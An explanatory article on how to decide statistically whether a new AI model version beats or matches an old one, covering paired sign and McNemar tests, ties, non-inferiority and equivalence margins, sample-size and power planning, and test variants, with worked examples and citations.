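# Deciding whether one model version is better than another: sample size, ties and sequential testing

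## Paired judgments, the two basic tests and the kinds of claim

Companies that build AI language models often replace them with new versions, which may come from further training or from a cheaper way of running the same model. Before releasing a new version, a company has to decide whether it is better than the old one, or at least no worse. Usually a team runs an evaluation, giving both versions the same prompts (questions, tasks or requests), scoring the answers and comparing the totals. The totals nearly always differ a little. Part of that gap may be a real difference that would reappear with fresh prompts, and part is luck in which prompts were chosen and which answers the models happened to produce.

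McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging a difference between correlated proportions, such as those that arise when the same people take two tests. The formulas apply unchanged when two model versions are run on the same test.

### Two running examples

Each prompt on which a team scores both versions, or compares their two answers, gives one paired judgment.

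Open-ended requests usually have no answer key, so a judge, human or AI, reads the two versions' answers and either picks the better one or calls a tie. In Example A, the judge compares answers to 1,000 prompts, and the new version wins 330, loses 270 and ties 400.

Other prompts have right and wrong answers. In Example B both versions answer 1,000 such questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
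|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 700 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 180 |

The old version gets 750 right and the new one 770, so accuracy goes from 75% to 77%.

A decisive pair, also called a discordant pair in the literature on McNemar's test, is a paired judgment that favours one version. Example A has 600 decisive pairs and Example B has 120. Every other paired judgment is a tie, which in Example B means that both versions got the question right or both got it wrong. The decisive rate, ψ, is the share of paired judgments that are decisive. It is 0.60 in A and 0.12 in B.

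The difference, δ, is the share of pairs that the new version wins minus the share it loses. It is 0.06 in A and 0.02 in B. In B, δ equals the gain in accuracy because the 700 questions that both versions got right cancel out. The decisive win share is the share of decisive pairs that the new version wins, which is 55% in A and about 58% in B. B has the higher decisive win share but the smaller difference, which is one reason to distinguish the two measures.

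Any test also needs to know how much a single paired judgment varies. Score it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The average score is δ. The squared score is 1 for every decisive pair and 0 for every tie, so its average is ψ. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

variance of one paired difference = ψ − δ²

or 0.5964 in A and 0.1196 in B. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference. It comes to 2.4 percentage points in A and 1.1 in B. The δ² term barely matters in either case. The noise comes almost entirely from the decisive rate.

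### What pairing buys

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses an exam analogy to explain why two models should answer identical questions. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap would be stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both had taken the same exam. Wang also plots the results of many models to show that those with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

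The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In Example B, the two versions' scores have variances of 0.1875 and 0.1771, which add up to 0.3646. The covariance is 0.1225, and subtracting it twice leaves 0.1196, the same value as ψ − δ² above. An analyst who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 1.1. A team that used different questions for each version would need about 3,050 per version to match the precision of 1,000 shared questions.

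The gain from pairing depends on how alike the two models are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and pairing cuts the variance by a third. The reduction is larger for closely related models. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared models with compressed or otherwise cheaper copies of themselves. They calculate that with accuracy around 50% and a decisive rate around 10%, typical figures for such copies, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, so a real loss of quality can be mistaken for noise.

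### The sign test and McNemar's test are one calculation

The sign test works on wins and losses, as in Example A:

1. Set the ties aside and count the decisive pairs, n = wins + losses.
2. Suppose that the versions are equally good, so that each decisive pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. On that supposition the number of wins averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2.
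4. Measure how far the actual number of wins lies from n/2, in standard deviations. After a line of algebra this is z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses).
5. Look up how often a fair coin would produce a z at least that far from zero. This is the p-value.

For Example A, z = 60/√600, or about 2.45, and p is about 0.014.

McNemar's test uses the two cells in the table of right and wrong answers where the versions disagree, 70 and 50. The test statistic is the square of their difference divided by their sum, 20²/120 = 3.33. If the versions are equally accurate, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared z. Its square root is 20/√120, or about 1.83, and p is about 0.07. This is the sign test again, with "only the new version right" as a win and "only the old version right" as a loss. The test doesn't use the counts of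 700 and 180, where the versions agree. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, explains why with pairs of twins, one of whom gets a treatment. If both twins pass or both fail, the pair carries no information about whether the treatment helps.

*Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure* (Hoover, 2005) applies planning methods made for McNemar's test to sign tests with many neutral outcomes, as in Example A. Statisticians disagree about whether neutral outcomes should be dropped when a judge has called them ties.

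One could also divide the estimated δ by its standard error, or use the bootstrap, which redraws the prompts at random from the existing set many times and recomputes the difference. Wang shows that both agree with the sign test up to a small approximation, because they use ψ − δ² for the variance where the sign test uses ψ. In Example B, this changes z only in the third decimal place. All these formulas rely on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approximation suits benchmarks with thousands of items but gives inadequate error estimates on small ones, where the exact variants of McNemar's test are safer.

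Because only the disagreements count, a team has to keep the result for every prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two headline averages are not enough to reconstruct any paired comparison afterwards. In Example B, the totals of 750 and 770 could come from 20 questions that only the new version got right and none that only the old one did, in which case p is below 0.00001. They could also come from 250 questions that only the new version got right and 230 that only the old one did, in which case p is 0.36.

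A high decisive rate is not evidence that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested a copy of a Llama model that stored its working memory in 8-bit numbers to save space. On 25,282 questions, 9.0% of the scores flipped, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the p-value was about 0.00002. Another 8-bit copy had nearly as many flips, 8.7%, but they went in both directions almost equally often, and the p-value was 0.60.

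### Reading the numbers

Step 2 assumes the null hypothesis, which is that δ is zero and a decisive pair is equally likely to favour either version. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) emphasises those other assumptions. A small p-value may arise because the prompts were not independent, or because someone tried several analyses and reported the best one. The paper also lists the most common misreading, which for Example B would be that p = 0.07 means there is a 7% chance that the versions are equally good. This is wrong because the calculation assumes that they are equally good, so it cannot give the probability that they are.

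The false positive rate is the probability of concluding that there is a difference when none exists. A team that acts when p is below 0.05 accepts a false positive rate of 5%. By that rule, the team would conclude that there is a difference in Example A but not in Example B.

These p-values are two-sided, meaning they count extreme results in either direction. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether a cheaper copy of a model has got worse. When the data favour the direction being tested, a one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. In a one-sided test of whether the new version is better, Example B would have p = 0.034 and pass at the 5% level. Greenland and colleagues regard a one-sided p-value as appropriate for a one-sided question, but the team has to choose the direction before it sees the results. If it chooses the direction after seeing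 which version is ahead, its false positive rate is 10% rather than 5%.

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of δ that a test at the 5% level would not reject. It is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval runs from 1.2 to 10.8 points for Example A and from −0.1 to 4.1 points for Example B. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many repetitions contain the true value.

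Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. If the new version in Example B really is 2 points better and 12% of pairs are decisive, a test on 1,000 questions has a power of only about 45%. The team could have calculated before running the test that it was more likely than not to miss a gain of that size.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It is about 3.1 points for Example B and 6.9 for Example A, roughly 2.8 standard errors in each case. Small benchmarks can reliably detect only much larger differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, has 45 paired scenarios and lists the detectable effect for each plausible number of decisive pairs. If ten of the 45 are decisive, at least nine of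 the ten must go the same way for an exact two-sided test to be significant at the 5% level.

*SudoBench* also uses a separate colour for results that are significant even though the observed difference is below the minimum detectable effect. Example A is one of these, since its 6-point difference is significant but the design can reliably detect only differences of at least 6.9 points. This can happen because significance requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors, while 80% power requires a true difference of 2.8. The 6-point gain may be an overestimate, though, because when a design has little power, the estimates that reach significance are too large on average.

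### Which prompts the conclusion covers

A p-value has to refer to some population. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and on that view the interval in Example B describes the gain over the whole pool. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes performance over a wider pool of similar questions, which it calls generalized accuracy, from performance on the fixed set, which it calls benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models in its data differ significantly on the fixed set but not over the wider pool.

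The same model can answer a question differently each time it is run. When Kübler and colleagues ran a model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the scores changed. So the new version's lead of 20 questions in Example B is somewhat uncertain even for those 1,000 questions, though less so than for the pool. If each version always repeated its answers, the lead on this fixed set would be certain and there would be nothing to test. Wang thinks the fixed set is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions.

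A team choosing a version for its users nearly always wants the wider claim, and should be honest about how the prompts were chosen. If the prompts in Example A are a random sample of last month's requests, the result covers last month's requests. If staff wrote them, it covers the sort of prompt that staff write, and no formula can determine whether customers write the same sort. Pairing does not remove a further limit, which applies when the question is about a training method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a difference between two realised sets of scores does not show that the underlying methods would differ again if someone repeated the whole process.

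### Better, no worse, or practically the same

The test so far has been for superiority, the claim that the new version is better (δ > 0). Teams often need less than that. For example, if the new version costs half as much to run, it may be enough that quality has not dropped noticeably.

That claim is non-inferiority, meaning the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the test for comparing a candidate model with a reference model. The null hypothesis is now that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the team must reject it to claim non-inferiority. With a margin of 2 points, the team claims non-inferiority if the lower end of the confidence interval for δ lies above −2. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, which is equivalent to applying this rule to a 95% interval.

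Equivalence is the claim that the versions differ by less than the margin in either direction. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. It also advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, before anyone sees the data. A common alternative is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range. Running each test at the 5% level corresponds to using a 90% interval, which makes the requirement slightly easier to meet.

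Example B has p = 0.07. It is tempting to report this as "no significant difference" and move on as if the versions were equal. The table sets Example B beside three other results that are also not significant, all with a decisive rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points:

| New version only right / old version only right | p | 95% interval for δ, in points | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
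| 70 / 50 of 1,000 (Example B) | 0.07 | −0.1 to +4.1 | yes | no |
| 50 / 70 of 1,000 | 0.07 | −4.1 to +0.1 | no | no |
| 7 / 5 of 100 | 0.56 | −4.8 to +8.8 | no | no |
| 605 / 595 of 10,000 | 0.77 | −0.6 to +0.8 | yes | yes |

The second row is Example B with the versions swapped. Its p-value is the same, but the new version may now be four points worse. The third row keeps the proportions of Example B with a tenth of the questions. Its p-value is much higher only because the team collected less data, though a careless reader might take it as better evidence that the versions are the same. (With 12 decisive pairs, the formula is also rough.) None of the four p-values shows superiority, and it takes the interval to distinguish the rows where a weaker claim holds from the rows where it fails. Example B supports non-inferiority at 2 points because its lower limit is −0.1, but only if the team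 chose that margin beforehand.

Published comparisons are often inconclusive in this way. *DRBENCHER* (2026) reports accuracies of 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.4% for Gemini Flash on 268 research questions, and correctly describes the difference as not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.243). Anyone claiming that the two models are equally good at the task would still have to state a margin and show the interval.

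A difference can also be statistically detectable but small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, checked whether models do equally well in both languages. On 900 paired puzzles per model, McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and the equivalence test, with a margin of 10 points, passed for all 12 models it covered. The paper describes this result as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The 10-point margin had a basis in this benchmark, whose difficulty bands allow the same tolerance, but it would be very generous for comparing two versions of one product.

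With enough data, almost any two versions will differ by a statistically significant amount. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had over eleven thousand paired trials, so it stopped testing for an exact null effect. It instead reports the smallest equivalence margin that the data support, which readers can compare with their own tolerance. For Example B that margin is 3.8 points, using one-sided tests at 5%.

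Whether a team releases a model can depend on which claim it tests. In the study by Kübler and colleagues, one compressed copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.20 points of accuracy on the pooled questions, with a standard error of 0.13. Their one-sided test for degradation gave a p-value of 0.063, which is not significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.45 points to a gain of about 0.05, so a team that tolerates a loss of half a point could call this copy non-inferior, but a team that tolerates only a quarter of a point could not.

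A margin can also be too narrow for the data to test. In Example B the 95% interval reaches 2.1 points to either side of the estimate, so even if the two versions had tied exactly, 60 questions to 60, the team would have needed more questions to show equivalence within 2 points by that rule.

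## How many paired judgments are needed

Before running either version, a team can estimate how many prompts it needs. To do this, it has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, guess how often the two versions will disagree, and decide how often it is willing to miss a difference of that size.

### Deriving the number from the variance

With N independent pairs, the standard error of the estimated difference is √((ψ − δ²)/N). The sample size follows from it:

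1. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. The estimate varies around the true δ. If the true δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all repetitions would fall short of the line, and the power would be 50%.
3. For 80% of repetitions to clear the line, the true δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.
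4. So δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for N gives

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² (ψ − δ²) / δ²

The first factor is about 7.85. For Example B, where δ is 0.02 and ψ is 0.12, the formula gives about 2,350 questions, more than twice the 1,000 in that example. For Example A, it gives about 1,300.

The statistician R. J. Connor published a slightly different form in 1987. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a planning command in a statistics package, uses it:

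N = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The two square roots differ because McNemar's test sets its threshold assuming δ is zero, which makes the variance ψ, while the actual variance is ψ − δ². The correction adds five or six pairs whatever the inputs, so Example B goes from 2,347 to 2,353. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares several versions of the formula and finds that they differ mainly in the variance they assume when a difference exists. According to the documentation of SAS, another statistics package, a 1968 formula by Miettinen tends to be slightly more accurate than Connor's but can understate the number needed. These choices matter only for very small evaluations.

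The table gives the number of pairs for 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, from the first formula:

| Decisive rate (ψ) | δ = 1 point | δ = 2 points | δ = 5 points | δ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 970 | 150 | impossible |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 3,920 | 620 | 150 |
| 40% | 31,390 | 7,840 | 1,250 | 310 |

One cell is impossible because a version cannot lead by 10 points if only 5% of pairs favour either side. All the figures assume independent prompts and a single comparison. Related prompts usually increase the number of pairs needed, and so does correcting for many comparisons.

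Halving δ quadruples N across each row, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. N also grows almost in proportion to ψ down each column, because wins and losses that cancel each other add noise without changing the average.

Stata's manual shows the same effect by varying the correlation between the paired outcomes. In its example, with 100 pairs and success rates of 53% and 43%, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the decisive rate from about 41% to about 11% and increases the power from 35% to 87%.

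### Preference judgments with ties

People who compare open-ended answers usually think in terms of the decisive win share, such as 55:45, instead of δ. If w is that share, δ = ψ(2w − 1). Putting this into the formula and counting only decisive pairs gives

decisive pairs needed ≈ 7.85 / (2w − 1)²

Detecting a 55:45 split takes about 780 decisive judgments, meaning judgments that aren't ties. If 40% of judgments are ties, the team needs 780/0.6, or about 1,300 judgments in total. A 60:40 split takes only about 200 decisive judgments, but a 52:48 split takes about 4,900.

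Hoover pointed out in 2005 that the software and textbooks of the time covered the sign test only for cases without ties. Entering the expected shares of wins and losses (33% and 27% for Example A) into a sample-size planner for McNemar's test accounts for ties. A team that forgot them would get 780 from the formula and collect that many judgments, but only about 470 would be decisive, and the power would be about 58%.

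If the split among decisive judgments is fixed at 55:45, more ties mean that more judgments are needed, because δ, the lead over all prompts, shrinks. At 80% ties, δ is only 2 points and the requirement rises to about 3,900 judgments. The table instead holds δ fixed, so a lower decisive rate there means fewer judgments. Before planning, a team therefore has to decide whether it cares about the lead over all prompts or the split among prompts where the judge had a preference.

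### When the number of prompts is fixed

Many teams use an existing benchmark and cannot choose N. They can turn the formula round to get the minimum detectable effect:

δ ≈ 2.80 √(ψ/N)

With a decisive rate of 20%, 200 prompts are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, 1,000 prompts about 4 points, and 10,000 prompts about 1.3 points.

The constants depend on the risks the team accepts. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases N by about a third, to 3,140 for Example B. At 80% power, a one-sided test at the 5% level replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and cuts N by about a fifth, to 1,850.

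For non-inferiority, the test measures distance from the margin instead of from zero. If the margin is m, the denominator becomes (δ + m)², so the number of pairs needed depends heavily on how good the new version really is. With a decisive rate of 12%, a margin of 2 points and a 95% interval, a team needs about 2,350 pairs for 80% power if the versions are equally good, the same as for detecting a 2-point gain. It needs about 590 if the new version is really 2 points better, and about 9,400 if it is 1 point worse, which is still within the margin. Showing equivalence takes more pairs, about 3,150 when the versions are exactly equal, if the whole 95% interval must fit inside the margins.

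### What differences are realistic

The formula is only as good as the δ that goes into it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether two public leaderboards had enough questions to support the gaps that they displayed. For the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, which ranked models with downloadable weights, Kotawala took the question-by-question scores of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests. That gives ten pairs of models per test and 40 comparisons. For each one, Kotawala calculated how many questions a paired test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the comparison unresolved if the test had fewer. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved:

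| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

These boundaries reflect the size of the tests. ARC-Challenge, for example, has only 1,172 questions. A larger test can resolve smaller gaps, but even a very large one leaves some unresolved. In version 2 of the leaderboard, Kotawala also examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were unresolved, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.86 points.

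The same ranking shows how much the decisive rate affects the sample size needed. The fifth and sixth models were 1.88 points apart and disagreed on 26% of the questions, so a test would need about 5,800 questions to detect the gap. The top two models were only 1.18 points apart, but a test would need only about 1,700 questions because they disagreed on just 3%.

Those top two were calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, which are successive versions of one model, judging by their names. The newer one correctly answered 253 questions that the older one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 111. This is only one comparison from one model family, because published question-level results for successive versions are scarce. Kotawala also ran four commercially hosted models in May 2026 and kept the 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions that all four completed. Those were enough questions to distinguish between OpenAI's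 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which took the top two places, but not between Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were 2.8 points apart.

Changes meant only to make a model cheaper to run can have even smaller effects. In the study by Kübler and colleagues, the compressed copy of Llama lost 0.20 points. Reliably detecting a true loss of that size would take more than three times as many questions as they used. A team that has changed a model only slightly should probably plan for a difference of one or two points at most, and so use the left half of the table.

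The old version's error count also limits how large a gain can be. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, studied controllers that check a model's answer and sometimes replace it. On 60 school mathematics problems, the model alone made four mistakes, so a controller that left correct answers untouched could improve at most four results. An exact McNemar test needs at least six decisive pairs to reach the 5% level, even when all of them favor the same version. With four, the p-value is 0.125, so even a perfect controller's improvement would not have been significant. Sethi discovered this after running the experiment, but could have found it beforehand, with no extra work, by counting the model's mistakes.

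Sethi also calculated that 60 tasks give only 7.9% power to detect a true gain of 5 points with no losses, and that 80% power would require 157 tasks. The table gives 150 when δ and ψ are both 5%, and Connor's form gives 155, so the approximation is fairly accurate even in this extreme case.

Kotawala also tested the formula on real scores from three of the 40 comparisons, with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points, by drawing 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size and running McNemar's test on each. Between 79.6% and 82.7% of the samples gave a significant result, close to the intended 80%. With a fifth fewer questions the figure fell to around 70%, and with a fifth more it rose to nearly 90%. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works when the inputs are right, but the formula used the difference from the same data that supplied the samples, so the test doesn't show whether a team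 can guess the inputs.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards publish the resolution ratio, q, which is the number of questions in a test divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A gap counts as resolved if q is at least 1. Example A has a q of 0.77 and Example B has 0.43, so neither gap counts as resolved.

A result can be significant and still have a q below 1, as in Example A. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, gemma-7b beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points with a p-value of 0.049, and q was about one half. For a single comparison, q is z squared divided by 7.85, so any result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a q of 0.49.

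Kotawala concedes that, for a single pair, q carries no information beyond the p-value. Statisticians have long criticised calculating power after an experiment from the observed difference, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a study of statistical power in language research, advises against it for the same reason. Kotawala defends q as a description of the benchmark, not a measure of whether a ranking is true. Kotawala also argues that q is easier to interpret than a p-value and combines more naturally with corrections for related questions and multiple comparisons.

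That defence is reasonable for someone who maintains a leaderboard and wants to know how large the next test should be. But all the uncertainty in the observed gap carries over to q. If the true gap were at the top of Example B's 95% interval, about 540 questions would be enough. If it were zero, which the interval includes, no number would be enough. Kotawala found the same problem after resampling the data for the seven closest comparisons on the first leaderboard. Four remained unresolved throughout the 90% range of the resampled results, while the other three were resolved in part of that range and unresolved in the rest.

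The objection no longer applies if the team chooses δ in advance. Sethi uses the ratio this way, dividing the 60 tasks by the 157 needed to detect a 5-point gain, which gives 0.38. A team with the 1,000 questions of Example B could calculate q for the smallest gain that would justify a release. If that gain is 3 points, q is 0.96 and the questions are nearly enough. If it is 1 point, q is 0.11, and the team would know before running the test that it was far too small.

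### Three planning errors

**Ignoring the pairing.** Miller gives an unpaired formula for comparing models when two teams publish accuracies without releasing the models' answers. The standard error of the difference is the square root of SE_A² + SE_B², where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two accuracies. Using this formula to plan a paired evaluation replaces ψ − δ² with the sum of the two variances. For Example B, that gives about 7,150 questions instead of 2,350. Across Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula overestimated the number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). A team that makes this mistake wastes money or gives up on an evaluation it could have afforded.

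Kotawala calls the larger number Miller's formula, which is a little unfair because Miller's own sample-size formula assumes paired analysis. In Miller's worked example, the variance of the paired difference is one ninth, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. The table shows how much that advice depends on the example. With the same variance, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 8,700 questions.

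A team with only an unpaired sample-size calculator may adjust for pairing by multiplying the output by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores. Adjusting the wrong output can make the sample too small. In Kotawala's example, the versions score 65% and 60% and ρ is 0.30. According to Kotawala, three common tools (a textbook formula by Cohen, the program G*Power and the R package pwr) give 736, and 736 × 0.7 is 515. The right answer is 1,028 questions. With 515, the power would be about 51% instead of 80%.

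The factor of two arises because the figure of 736 accounts for the noise in only one version's score, as if the other's accuracy were known exactly. An unpaired comparison needs about 1,470 questions for each version, and 1,470 × 0.7 is about 1,030. Calculators follow different conventions that are easy to confuse, so a team should check the output against the variance formula. Entering ψ and δ directly avoids the problem.

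**Treating the tie rate as known.** Nietert and Dooley (2011), in *The power of the sign test given uncertainty*, studied clinical trials in which each patient tries two treatments and some do equally well on both. They calculated the test's power under 64 combinations of conditions when the share of ties was uncertain. Power fell below the usual 80% in 46 of them and below 70% in ten.

Uncertainty about the tie rate lowers average power even if the guess is right on average. Suppose a team plans 1,300 preference judgments to detect a 55:45 split, expecting 40% ties. If 60% are ties, only 520 judgments are decisive and power is about 63%. If 20% are ties, 1,040 are decisive and power is about 90%. If both outcomes are equally likely, average power is about 76%, which is lower than it would be with 40% ties, because the extra ties reduce power by more than the fewer ties increase it.

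Whether it is riskier to guess the share of discordant pairs too high or too low depends on what the team holds fixed. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute of veterinary epidemiology, describes this share as the input most often guessed badly and warns that guessing too high leaves a study underpowered. That is right for its method, which fixes the ratio of wins to losses. But when a team fixes δ, as it usually does for accuracy, guessing too low leaves the study underpowered. If the team in Example B collected 2,350 questions assuming 12% would be discordant, and the true rate was 20%, its power would be about 58%.

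### Estimating the decisive rate

The best way to estimate ψ is to run both versions on a small set of similar prompts. Card and colleagues tested how well this works with 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. For every pair of models, they measured the rate of agreement on the validation questions, which developers can use freely, and on the hidden test questions. The two rates had a correlation of 0.99. In the same data, 19 of 143 submissions had improved enough on the validation questions to predict at least 80% power on the test, and 14 of those 19 (74%) improved significantly there. These results apply when the pilot prompts come from the same source as the main ones and nobody has tuned the models on the pilot prompts.

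A pilot has its own sampling error. If 24 of 200 pilot pairs are decisive, the estimate of ψ is 12%, with a 95% range of roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. The required number of pairs for detecting a 2-point difference is then between about 1,460 and 3,230. With 500 pilot pairs, that range narrows to about 1,800 to 2,900. A cautious team would plan for a number towards the upper end.

The team should base δ on the smallest difference that would change its decision, not on the difference estimated in the pilot. With 500 pairs and a decisive rate of 12%, the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of that estimate, so the pilot cannot distinguish a 2-point gain from no gain.

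Without a pilot, a team can still put limits on the decisive rate, ψ. It is at least δ and at most the sum of the two versions' error rates. For accuracies of 75% and 77%, the limits are 2% and 48%, which correspond to about 390 and 9,400 questions. That range is too wide to help much, but the limits are more useful when both versions score near the top of the scale. If both score above 95%, the decisive rate is below 10%.

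A team can also correct its guess partway through the evaluation, provided that nobody looks at which version is ahead:

1. The team starts with its best guess, say 12%, and plans 2,350 questions to detect a 2-point difference.
2. After 1,000 questions, a script reports only how many pairs were decisive. It does not show the wins, the losses or either version's accuracy.
3. If the count is 200, the decisive rate is about 20%, and the team raises the total to about 3,900.
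4. The team runs the test once, at the new total.

This does not raise the false positive rate of the sign test. If the versions are equally good, each decisive pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and the number of tosses gives no information about how they landed. The false positive rate is no longer guaranteed if someone sees the two accuracies, because their difference is the result. For preferences with a target such as 55:45, an even simpler plan is to keep collecting judgments until 780 of them are decisive.

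For scores other than win, loss or tie, such as marks out of ten, the variance of the paired score differences replaces ψ − δ² in the formula, and a pilot can estimate it. In Kotawala's simulations with graded scores, the resulting sample size was accurate to within about 6%. Card and colleagues recommend simulation as a more general method. The evaluating team writes down what it assumes about the data, generates thousands of artificial evaluations, applies the planned test to each, and counts how often the test finds the difference. It can then repeat this for several plausible values of ψ and δ. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) provides sk-power, an open-source Python library for this kind of planning.

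### What low power does to significant results

An evaluation that is too small misses some real differences and exaggerates the ones it finds. For a new model that is truly 2 points better, with a decisive rate of 10% and a test of 500 questions, Card and colleagues estimate the power at about 25%. Among the runs that reach significance, the average observed gain is 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

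This happens because, with 500 questions and this decisive rate, an observed difference has to be at least about 2.8 points to be significant. An observed gain of 2 points, which is the true gain, is therefore never significant.

At very low power, some significant results favour the worse model. If the true gain in the same 500-question test were half a point, the power would be about 6% by the normal approximation. Roughly one significant result in six would then favour the worse model, and the average significant result would be nearly seven times too large. With a true gain of 2 points, significant results very rarely favour the worse model. A team that makes many small changes and keeps those that pass an underpowered test can therefore expect the combined improvement to be smaller than the sum of the measured gains.

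Card and colleagues also compared the average improvement claimed in papers on the tests in GLUE, a popular set of language benchmarks at the time, with the smallest improvement each test could reliably detect. On three tests, the average claimed improvement was below that minimum. On MRPC, which has 1,725 questions, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points, while the minimum detectable effect was 1.62. Human evaluations were often small too. Of 117 comparisons in papers from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. Smaller studies tended to report slightly larger effects, as one would expect if exaggerated results were being selected for publication, but the trend was weak and not significant (p = 0.32).

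More recently, Wang cited the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3 models as an example of evaluation with low power, and Basile and colleagues said that many evaluations in the field remain underpowered and lead to overstated claims.

Researchers working on long-video question answering typically claim gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) ran several methods on 200 questions and then on the full set of 900 that contained them. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 to 10.4 points. Three of four estimated gains were 1.6 to 3.8 times as large on the 200 questions as on the 900, and the fourth changed sign, from −3.0 points to +0.6.

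Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions for one comparison, in which a method for choosing video frames scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames on the full set. The lead reversed in 35.8% of the subsets, and only 2.8% gave a significant result. A reversal is not necessarily an error, because the 95% interval for the full set runs from −1.7 to +4.1 points and so leaves the true direction unknown. Lin had developed the system on the original 200 questions, which may partly explain the larger estimates there. The random subsets avoid that problem, but 95% of their estimates still covered a range 10.5 points wide.

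## Which version of McNemar's test to run

The p-value of 0.07 for Example B came from the large-sample version of McNemar's test. Other versions give nearly the same answer when the evidence is strong, but their answers can differ when the p-value is close to 5% or few pairs are decisive. Both situations are common when a team compares two versions of one model.

### Six ways to calculate the p-value

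Let b be the number of wins and c the number of losses, so b = 70 and c = 50 in Example B. The large-sample test compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution. Because that distribution is continuous and wins come in whole numbers, Edwards proposed a continuity correction in 1948 that subtracts 1 from |b − c|, giving (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). The standard R function for McNemar's test applies the correction by default. In an invented example from Fay, with nine pairs one way and two the other, p is 0.070 with the correction and 0.035 without it.

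The exact test avoids the approximation by counting coin tosses directly:

p = 2 × (probability of min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses)

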